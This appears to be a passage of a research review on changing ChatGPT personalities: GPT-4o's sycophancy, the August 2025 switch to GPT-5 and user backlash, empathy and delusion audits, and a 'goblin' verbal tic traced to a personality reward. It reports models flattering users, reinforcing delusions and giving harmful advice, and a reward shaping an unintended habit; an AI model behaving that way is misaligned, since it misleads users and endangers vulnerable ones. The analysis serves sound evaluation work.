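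After the backlash, VentureBeat reported on another test, in which researchers asked GPT-4o and its competitors for personal advice to see whether the models protected the user's self-image. Here too, the label "GPT-4o" does not show which version was tested.

The closest usable evidence on the April version may come from tests of the March version. OpenAI's release notes list no newly trained GPT-4o after the rollback, only a change to its system instructions on 12 May. If the notes are complete, chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the March version when the SpiralBench project tested it in August 2025 and when Kirgis and colleagues tested it in October. The similar results on the two dates are consistent with this. In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o more sycophantic than GPT-5 and less willing to push back. That supports Altman's remark that the problem did not begin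 in April, but it does not show how much worse the April version was.

Researchers could still use saved conversations to measure how the update changed the model's replies. They could ask volunteers for their complete ChatGPT histories and use a judge model, as Findeis and colleagues did for Llama 4 Maverick, to compare replies from 25 to 27 April with those from the weeks before. They would need complete histories because screenshots are a selection of the worst cases. They would also have to account for people who began sending the model ridiculous ideas on purpose.

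### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, to let some users opt in to early testing of certain models, and to base training more on long-term satisfaction. Users would be able to choose among default personalities.

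Outsiders can check few of these promises. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. This shows that the company could act on its own monitoring, though the fault was not sycophancy. OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates. Its notes on the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant list none, and those on the May update to GPT-5.5 Instant list only the loss of one editing feature.

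OpenAI's report on GPT-5 included sycophancy scores. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, appears to list them. A lower score is better.

| Model | Sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 5.2 | −64% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.0 | −72% |

In early trials with real users, sycophancy from the fast model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. It is reassuring that the offline and online figures agree, because good offline results in April had been a poor guide to the model's behavior with real users.

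The listing does not identify which version of GPT-4o was compared with GPT-5, and the version matters. In *Feedback Forensics*, GPT-5 complimented users more often than the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o did. Both results can be correct if GPT-4o had become much more flattering by mid-2025, making GPT-5 less flattering than the version it replaced but more flattering than the November 2024 snapshot. The two tests also measured different things, since sycophancy includes more than compliments.

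*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models give in to a user with how often they revise an answer for a good reason. The two rates rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. A new version could therefore get a lower sycophancy score partly because it has become less likely to revise its answers even when it should. OpenAI's figures would be more informative alongside a measure of how readily GPT-5 accepts valid corrections.

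### Complaints after GPT-5

Complaints about sycophancy continued with GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues, who simulated a delusional user, still counted nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn in the app, and GPT-5 was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The rate is probably lower in ordinary chats. In the study by Noshin and colleagues, a Reddit user with health anxiety complained that GPT-5 agreed with everything and supplied illness statistics that made the anxiety worse.

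Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time. They scored only the first reply to each message, so the test would not detect a model that becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

OpenAI was still revising its Model Spec in August 2026, when it clarified how a model should handle a user's false or unsupported premises. The following month, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that users found recent versions less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o. Reddit users disagreed about whether ChatGPT had become less sycophantic, and the article suggested that its flattery might only have become harder to spot.

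## The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Many users called GPT-5 cold, and within five days OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users. It withdrew the model again in February 2026. One study found no loss of empathy in newer models, but it tested neither of the versions users were comparing. An audit of the ChatGPT app found that GPT-5 flattered a simulated user about half as much as GPT-4o did.

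### From replacement to retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from each ChatGPT account as soon as the account received GPT-5, and old GPT-4o chats then opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). The autoswitcher, which chooses the model that answers each message, also failed for part of the first day. Altman admitted in a post reproduced by Willison that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Some of the earliest complaints may be about that fault rather than the new model's manner.

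| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Altman announced that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep GPT-4o |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returned to the model menu for all paying users |
| 15 August 2025 | OpenAI announced a warmer GPT-5 |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, together with the original GPT-5 |
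| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest in the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lost GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the last two GPT-4o chat snapshots in the API |

According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), the warmer GPT-5 was supposed to add small touches such as "Good question", and OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. The Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study recognised sycophancy partly by replies that opened with praise for the question.

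VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of the model. But when OpenAI (2026) announced its removal from ChatGPT on 29 January, it gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said it had since built those qualities into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, however, four people with AI companions said the newer models did not communicate in the same way.

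The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. Only paying users could select it, but OpenAI's percentage seems to be a share of all users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

The API followed a different timetable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* covers only chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. Developers had three months' notice of its removal. Dated snapshots stayed available, with OpenAI scheduling the May 2024 snapshot for shutdown in October 2026 and the August and November 2024 snapshots for January 2027. All three are older than the GPT-4o that users wanted back, so outside researchers have had no way to give that version a questionnaire or any other new test since April 2026, when business and education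 customers lost their remaining access.

### What users said they had lost

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts with this hashtag, written on X by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and marked which of ten kinds of dependence on the model it expressed.

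About 27% of the posts (402) expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. Thirteen percent (192) expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 93 posts expressed both. Some users had given their chatbot a name and believed it could exist only on GPT-4o. Others described GPT-5 as less creative, or complained that its arrival had disrupted a business they had built around the old model.

The 13% figure overstates how many people complained about effects on their work. Only 55 posts were coded for productivity and automation, and one for relying on the model's decisions. Most of the 192 posts counted in that figure must have received another code, probably the one for feeling respected and understood, which Lai's codebook also lists under instrumental dependency. More than 27% of posts may express attachment, because users treated the model as more than a tool in 489 posts (33%), which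 the codebook classes as a kind of relationship.

Loss of choice may have been an even more common complaint. For the statistical analysis, Lai used a word list that flagged 72 posts as explicit complaints of this kind, based on terms such as "no option" or "forced". The coders had also marked 58.3% of these posts, but the list caught only 12.3% of all the posts they had marked, so they must have marked about 72 × 0.583/0.123 = 341 posts (23%). A similar calculation gives about 665 posts (45%) when vaguer complaints are included, such as that the change came without warning.

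Posts that the list flagged for complaints about lost choice were twice as likely as the rest to mention users' rights (31% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that removing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. However, the word lists for the two themes seem to overlap. "Removed without consent" counts as a complaint about lost choice, and "consent" counts as a claim about rights, so a single phrase could put a post in both groups and create the link.

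These percentages don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, because ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts and people who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

Attachment also seems to have varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Attachment was the main theme in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI. Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared the two models' performance.

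Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users think of themselves more in terms of their relationships. The study doesn't test this, and the coding rules may have widened the gap. Naito and GPT-5 coded the posts separately and disagreed on 27 of them. Naito settled those cases, and the rule for ambiguous posts was to choose the more emotional category. Emotionally ambiguous posts were more common in Japanese. In the most extreme case, where all 27 were Japanese posts wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese share would fall to 42%, close to the English share. The rule's real effect was probably much smaller.

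Unlike Lai and Naito, a Harvard team led by Julian De Freitas looked at what users had been writing before the update. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: the arrival of GPT-5 and a February 2023 update to the companion app Replika that removed erotic roleplay.

| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Loss posts that mention mental health |
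|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | 15% |
| Replika | 13% | 38% | 20% |

(The last column covers only posts that expressed loss of an attachment.)

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also increased on both forums, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the old version back.

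The before-and-after comparison makes it much more likely that the update caused the rise in negative posts. It can't show which part of the update caused it, since the autoswitcher broke and the model menu disappeared on the same day that the model's manner changed. De Freitas also cautions that the team measured words, not clinical symptoms, and that Reddit users may be unusually heavy users.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), suggests that restoring GPT-4o would have helped only partly. In an experiment with users of AI companions, a companion that turned colder seemed less like a different individual if users could return to the original. Users with that option still reported more mourning than those whose companion had not changed.

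### Scoring replies for empathy

This evidence is all about users. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether the models themselves had changed by giving three OpenAI models the same emotional conversations and scoring every reply. They had expected GPT-4o to score highest for empathy.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six in which the user treats the chatbot as a companion. They include panic attacks, a recent bereavement, a 17-year-old who self-harms, a lonely retiree and a user who tries to manipulate the model through guilt. Each conversation has ten user messages. The user discloses a problem, presses for advice, becomes more attached or dependent, and then brings up a new difficulty before the conversation settles down. The messages were fixed in advance, regardless of the model's replies.

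Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. They included o4-mini by accident, when a configuration error substituted it for GPT-4o, and kept the results. They ran each model through each scenario five times, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply on six scales from 1 to 10, based on the whole conversation up to that point.

| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
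|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between the models overall. In the mental health scenarios alone, the difference was significant (p = 0.023), but the newer models scored higher, the opposite of what users had claimed.

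GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Both effects were moderate. In randomly chosen pairs of conversations, one from each model, GPT-5-mini has the higher crisis score 36 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o leads by the same margin on advice safety. Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-4o as cautious but sometimes missing danger, and GPT-5-mini as alert but sometimes saying too much.

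The two models' scores differed widely at particular moments, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 while the 17-year-old was disclosing self-harm in the second and third messages, but GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. With the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10.0 at the first message to 4.0 at the eighth, when GPT-5-mini's was still about 9.9. In the panic attack scenario, GPT-4o scored higher for advice safety, with 9.68 compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

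Results for single scenarios are less secure than the overall ones, because each model had only five runs. If two models are equal, every run of one will still beat every run of the other in about one comparison out of 126. With 14 scenarios, six scales and three pairs of models, there are 252 comparisons, so about two such results could occur by chance. Keeman and Keeman highlight three, of which the self-harm result is the most believable because it agrees with the overall rise in crisis detection.

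### Could the test have detected a loss of warmth?

Assuming the 70 conversations per model are independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's empathy score minus GPT-4o's runs from about −0.13 to +0.33 on a scale out of ten. If the scale measures what users missed, this interval excludes a loss larger than about 0.13 points, so the number of conversations is not the result's main weakness.

But the study tested the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which was a year older than the model that ChatGPT users lost. If OpenAI's updates in between made GPT-4o warmer, the study's results would not reflect the warmth that people wanted back.

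GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini might come from size as well as generation. Keeman and Keeman chose GPT-5-mini as the minimum that a free ChatGPT user would get. They date the protest to January 2026, when most people were already using GPT-5.2, which the study did not test either.

The system prompt could also have hidden a difference between the models. It described each model as a supportive assistant and instructed it to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations." Keeman and Keeman say they were measuring default behaviour, but a model that isn't warm by default may become warm when instructed to. The ChatGPT app used OpenAI's own system prompt instead.

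A ceiling effect is another possibility. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, so the judge gave most conversations nearly the same score. It might give a 9 both to a reply that a reader would find affectionate and to one they would find merely competent. Keeman and Keeman could have checked for this by telling GPT-4o to be curt and seeing whether its empathy score fell. They used only one prompt, so nobody knows how cold a reply has to be before this judge lowers its score.

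Keeman and Keeman also did not compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, though they plan to. They disclose that Michael Keeman founded the company that owns the scoring platform, EmpathyC. A company that sells empathy scores has an interest in showing that its scores measure something users can't see. However, the result went against what Keeman and Keeman had predicted.

The paper offers two explanations for why users felt a loss. The first is that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so it occasionally produced an unusually perceptive one that people remembered. Empathy scores did vary more for GPT-4o (a standard deviation of 0.73, against 0.63 for GPT-5-mini), but that gap could easily arise by chance, and the extra spread could come from worse conversations rather than better ones. The second is that users took GPT-4o's refusals to give medical advice as a sign of care. Both explanations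 are guesses, because no users took part in the study.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app

The audit by Kirgis and colleagues came closer to what users experienced, because it tested both models in the ChatGPT app as well as through the API. Another model played the user and brought up 14 topics, mostly conspiracy theories and the beginnings of mania. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. Two of them graded each reply, marking every instance of a behaviour as 1 (mild), 2 or 3 (strong). The scores below are average totals per turn.

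| Behaviour | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, app | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Calming the situation | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 1.63 |
| Changing to a safer subject | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.29 |
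| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In the app, sycophancy fell by 0.88 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, about three times the standard error of the difference. The rise in pushback, 0.13, is smaller than its standard error. GPT-5 therefore praised and encouraged the simulated user much less, but there is no good evidence that it contradicted the user more. (Because a strong instance counts three times, GPT-5's score of 0.78 probably represents fewer than 0.78 sycophantic remarks per turn.)

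The graders often disagreed about single replies. Their sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.21, although averaging over 14 conversations removes much of that noise. The graders were assistants who worked in ChatGPT by hand, so they probably also knew which model they were grading. But GPT-5, used as a third grader, gave the same overall ranking.

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. ChatGPT may have passed some sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model during the audit, as OpenAI had announced it might. If so, some replies under GPT-4o's name came from another model, and the table understates the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Subscribers who had won GPT-4o back also did not always get it.

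The results by topic give this explanation some support. In the app, GPT-4o's helpful behaviour outweighed its harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies, which would be less likely to look like emergencies. Yet one assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user for about five turns and then began to escalate rapidly. If the conversation had been switched to another model because it was sensitive, switching back as the user got worse would be odd. Different safety instructions in the app could also explain the gap.

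The date of the test also matters. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API conversations in early October. By then OpenAI had made GPT-5 warmer, and harmful behaviour, which had dominated the alias's replies in mid-August, no longer did. If the alias matched the app, the GPT-5 that people first called cold still readily went along with delusions, so its coldness can't have been mainly a matter of disagreeing with users.

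The audit and the empathy study tested different models, but their findings wouldn't necessarily conflict even if the models were the same. A new version could validate users' feelings as much as the old one, which raises an empathy score, while giving less of the overt praise that counts as sycophancy. Users may not distinguish validation from praise, so some of what they called empathy in GPT-4o may have been flattery. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which people rated GPT-4's replies as about 31% more empathetic than human ones, although the replies relied heavily on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance.

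A personality inventory would probably have missed this change. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 82 out of 100 for agreeableness in the BFI comparison of API models described earlier. This is only weak evidence, because that study did not use the chat versions either.

None of these tests could detect some of the changes that users complained about. Kirgis and colleagues mention users who said that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations each began with no shared history, and the audit used temporary chats, which have no memory of earlier ones. To test this complaint, researchers would need long-standing users to donate their saved conversations. They could then ask these users to compare GPT-4o's old replies with a newer model's replies to the same messages, without telling them which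 model wrote which.

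## Goblin metaphors and later tone changes in the GPT-5 versions

From November 2025, ChatGPT's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures increasingly often. OpenAI published figures on the change and traced it to a reward meant for one optional personality. It concluded that reusing the models' outputs as training data had helped spread the pattern. For the other tone changes it announced between GPT-5.1 and GPT-6, OpenAI mostly described what users should notice and gave no measurement of tone.

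### How OpenAI found the habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the goblin metaphors to just after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

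OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped, which are the usual signs of a fault in a model. In March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI checked where the words occurred and found them mostly in chats where users had selected Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who avoids self-seriousness.

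### How concentrated it was

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its share of the mentions was therefore 66.7/2.5 = 26.7 times its share of the responses. The contrast with ChatGPT's other responses is even greater, because those made up 97.5% of the total and produced only 33.3% of the mentions:

(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 = 78.

The average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response in any other style.

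This would have made the habit obvious to users who had selected Nerdy and hard for others to notice. If 5 in every 10,000 responses contained the word, once each, it would appear in one of every 75 Nerdy responses and about one of every 5,900 others. Someone reading 20 responses a day would see it roughly every four days with Nerdy selected, and about once in ten months without it. A sample of 500 default replies, the number that Findeis and colleagues collected from each model, would probably not contain it. OpenAI could detect the rise because it could count words across all of ChatGPT.

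The concentration does not prove that training caused the habit. People who choose a personality called Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games, and prompting any model to use playful language may produce odd metaphors.

### How a reward became a habit

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with those words. If the words had not affected the reward, this would have happened in about half of the datasets. Both sets of outputs answered the same tasks, so users' interests cannot explain the difference.

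That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI also tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If they tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy outputs, for example, they would also have roughly tripled in other outputs, perhaps from 0.01% to 0.03%. A habit can spread this way to every user while most mentions still come from Nerdy.

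OpenAI's explanation has five steps:

1. The reward gives playful answers higher scores, and some of those answers happen to contain a creature metaphor.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write such metaphors. The same weights produce its answers in every style, so the habit also appears without the Nerdy prompt.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, part of post-training.
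4. A model trained on those examples picks up the metaphor even if nobody rewards it.
5. If the reward is still in use, it strengthens a habit that is already more common than before.

In an invented example, a reward that triples the rate of goblin mentions would raise one version from 2 mentions per 1,000 answers to 6. If the next version learned from those answers and started at 6, the same reward would raise it to 18.

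OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The report does not describe OpenAI retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. The evidence is still better than for the sycophantic update of April 2025, which OpenAI blamed on a new reward without publishing how that reward had scored flattering answers.

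### Why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. The retirement reduced goblin mentions immediately, and OpenAI reports a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning model then in ChatGPT. Total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if former Nerdy users then saw them only as often as everyone else. But retiring Nerdy didn't change the model's weights, so its milder tendency to mention goblins outside Nerdy would have remained.

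GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy option. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality that first encouraged it. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's hidden prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction barred the model from talking about goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Like the system prompt patch of April 2025, this suppressed the behaviour without retraining the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could compare how the same weights behave with and without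 it.

The March announcements mentioned none of this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) gave simpler options and better responses as the reasons for retiring Nerdy on 17 March. The goblin report came out six weeks later.

Questionnaire scores gave no hint of the habit either. Fedorinina and colleagues found almost the same 16PF profile for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### The tone changes OpenAI announced

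Most people use ChatGPT's Instant models, which answer without long reasoning. The table lists the changes OpenAI announced to their manner, followed by the later models used for everyday chat. GPT-5.4 is missing because OpenAI never released an Instant version of it.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI said it had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer and more conversational |
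| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Kept the warmer tone, with clearer explanations |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant (system prompt only) | More conversational, with a tone better suited to the context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
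| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More concise, with fewer emojis and needless follow-up questions |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "More fun to talk to" |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Replies that mix text, visuals and interactive tools |

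The first nine changes came about four weeks apart on average, and some moved the tone in different directions. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, and three months later its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) said the new model was warmer still because users wanted one that was enjoyable to talk to.

By March, OpenAI was correcting a tone that could feel "cringe". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* describes the problem as an overbearing manner and unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions.

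The details of the June update are mostly about usefulness, although it sounds like the largest change of tone. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that the company announced the update on X and explained it in its release notes. There, OpenAI said the model would better understand the goal behind a question, pay more attention to users' constraints, and use less templated formatting. It also said the model should adapt when users push back, instead of repeating itself. Adapting is an improvement when the user is right but sycophantic otherwise, and OpenAI gave no figures in the notes for either case.

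### What evidence OpenAI offered

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". The figures released with the model concerned accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) fell by up to 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it.

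OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions but supports its claims about manner with sample replies. In one example, a user shows the model some faulty algebra and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both say yes at first, then find that the answer fails. OpenAI prefers the newer reply because it also finds the mistake. One example can't show how often either model approves wrong work.

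Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model* reports 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines, figures that relate more closely to style. The wording suggests that they describe a single sample reply, so they are weak evidence of the model's usual length.

### What others measured and noticed

*Feedback Forensics*, an outside check on two of these releases, does not support the claim that GPT-5.1 was warmer. Judged by Gemini, GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5 for both friendliness and compliments. But GPT-5.1's replies were much shorter, which leaves less room for friendly remarks, and the test did not use ChatGPT's own system prompt.

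Users also complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, which may be consistent with those scores because a model can be too casual without being kind or complimentary. The Claude judge found GPT-5.1 much more casual than GPT-4o, but the Gemini judge did not. GPT-5.3 then regained much of the lost friendliness, although OpenAI had not listed this among its aims.

The three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant are harder to compare because OpenAI offered the model to programmers under the alias chat-latest. Anyone relying on that name needed to have saved replies before the June update for a comparison.

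Users may also notice changes that OpenAI has not announced. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that ChatGPT had begun to swear without prompting. The journalist's colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had noticed it too. These are anecdotes, and the journalist had used milder swear words earlier in the chat. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 two weeks earlier, but in its note it mentioned only more reliable facts, more focused answers and a control for how long the model thinks.

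The GPT-6 announcement in October was about the format of replies rather than their tone. OpenAI's notes show that GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna are separate models. GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users in August, and GPT-6 Luna did in October. Fedorinina and colleagues use both names, so their Luna scores cannot be assigned to either release with confidence.

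## Why a questionnaire can miss a change that users notice

A personality questionnaire could miss a change in a chat model for three reasons. Its items may not cover the behaviour that changed, the old version's score may already be near the top of the scale, or the model's description of itself may have little to do with how it treats users. There is some evidence for each, but most of the evidence on self-description comes from comparing different models, which doesn't show whether a questionnaire would detect an update to a single model.

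### What the items ask about

A model might begin to flatter its users but still describe itself accurately. Its agreeableness score on the BFI-44 would then rise only if the flattery changed the correct answer to some of the nine items that measure agreeableness.

| "I see myself as someone who..." | Would flattery change an accurate answer? |
|---|---|
| is helpful and unselfish with others | Unclear, since praise for a bad plan pleases the user but doesn't help |
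| has a forgiving nature | No |
| is generally trusting | Perhaps, if the model also accepts doubtful claims |
| is considerate and kind to almost everyone | Perhaps slightly |
| likes to cooperate with others | No, since it already did what users asked |
| tends to find fault with others (reverse) | Yes, since it criticises users' ideas less |
| starts quarrels with others (reverse) | No |
| can be cold and aloof (reverse) | Perhaps, if its tone also becomes warmer |
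| is sometimes rude to others (reverse) | No |

None of the items mentions praise, and only the one about finding fault would clearly change. If its score rose by one point, the trait mean would rise by 1/9 of a point, or 2.8 points out of 100. Given GPT-3.5's variation between runs, a study with ten runs per version can reliably detect a change of about 5 points, so it would probably miss the flattery. If the scores for trust and coldness also improved by one point each, the mean would rise by 8.3 points and the study would probably detect the change.

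The BFI-44 covers length a little better, but only two of its eight extraversion items, "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", relate to it. No item would register an increase in emoji or bold text. The closest item to the goblin metaphors is probably "has an active imagination", and a model could score high on that whether or not it mentioned goblins.

Researchers can write new items for some of these habits. Contreras included one about agreeing with users instead of objecting, and another about giving more background than users asked for. But nobody would have thought to write an item about goblins before that habit appeared.

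An item can still pick up a behaviour it doesn't name, because traits group behaviours that tend to occur together. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read chats with a bot that either flattered and agreed with the user or challenged the user's views. The readers rated the bot's sycophancy, and rated its personality using a ten-item version of the BFI. Agreeableness and sycophancy ratings correlated at 0.47 in one study and 0.26 in the next.

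That short version has only two agreeableness items, one about being trusting and one about finding fault. Flattery might affect both, but the ratings mostly reflected how readily the bot agreed with the user. Their correlation with flattery and eagerness to please was only 0.29 in the first study and 0.04 in the second. The BFI therefore measures only part of sycophancy, and it is weakest at measuring the flattery that users mocked in April 2025.

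### How much room is left at the top

The models in Shirakashi's study averaged about 4.5 out of 5 for agreeableness. A more agreeable successor to a typical model could therefore gain at most 0.5, or 12.5 points out of 100. Whether a study would notice depends on how much the score varies between runs. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable change gives the number of runs each version needs:

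runs = 2 × (2.8 × s/gain)².

The table uses GPT-3.5's standard deviation for agreeableness, s = 0.17.

| Starting score | Largest possible gain | Runs to detect all of it | Runs to detect half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.17 (GPT-4.1) | 0.83 | 1 | 3 |
| 4.50 (typical model) | 0.50 | 2 | 8 |
| 4.84 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.16 | 18 | 71 |
| 4.89 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.11 | 38 | 150 |

The figures for the last two models are probably too high, because answers vary less when nearly all are at the top of the scale. For a typical model, ten runs would be enough to detect even half of the possible gain. The ceiling is therefore a serious problem only for the highest-scoring models or for studies with very few runs.

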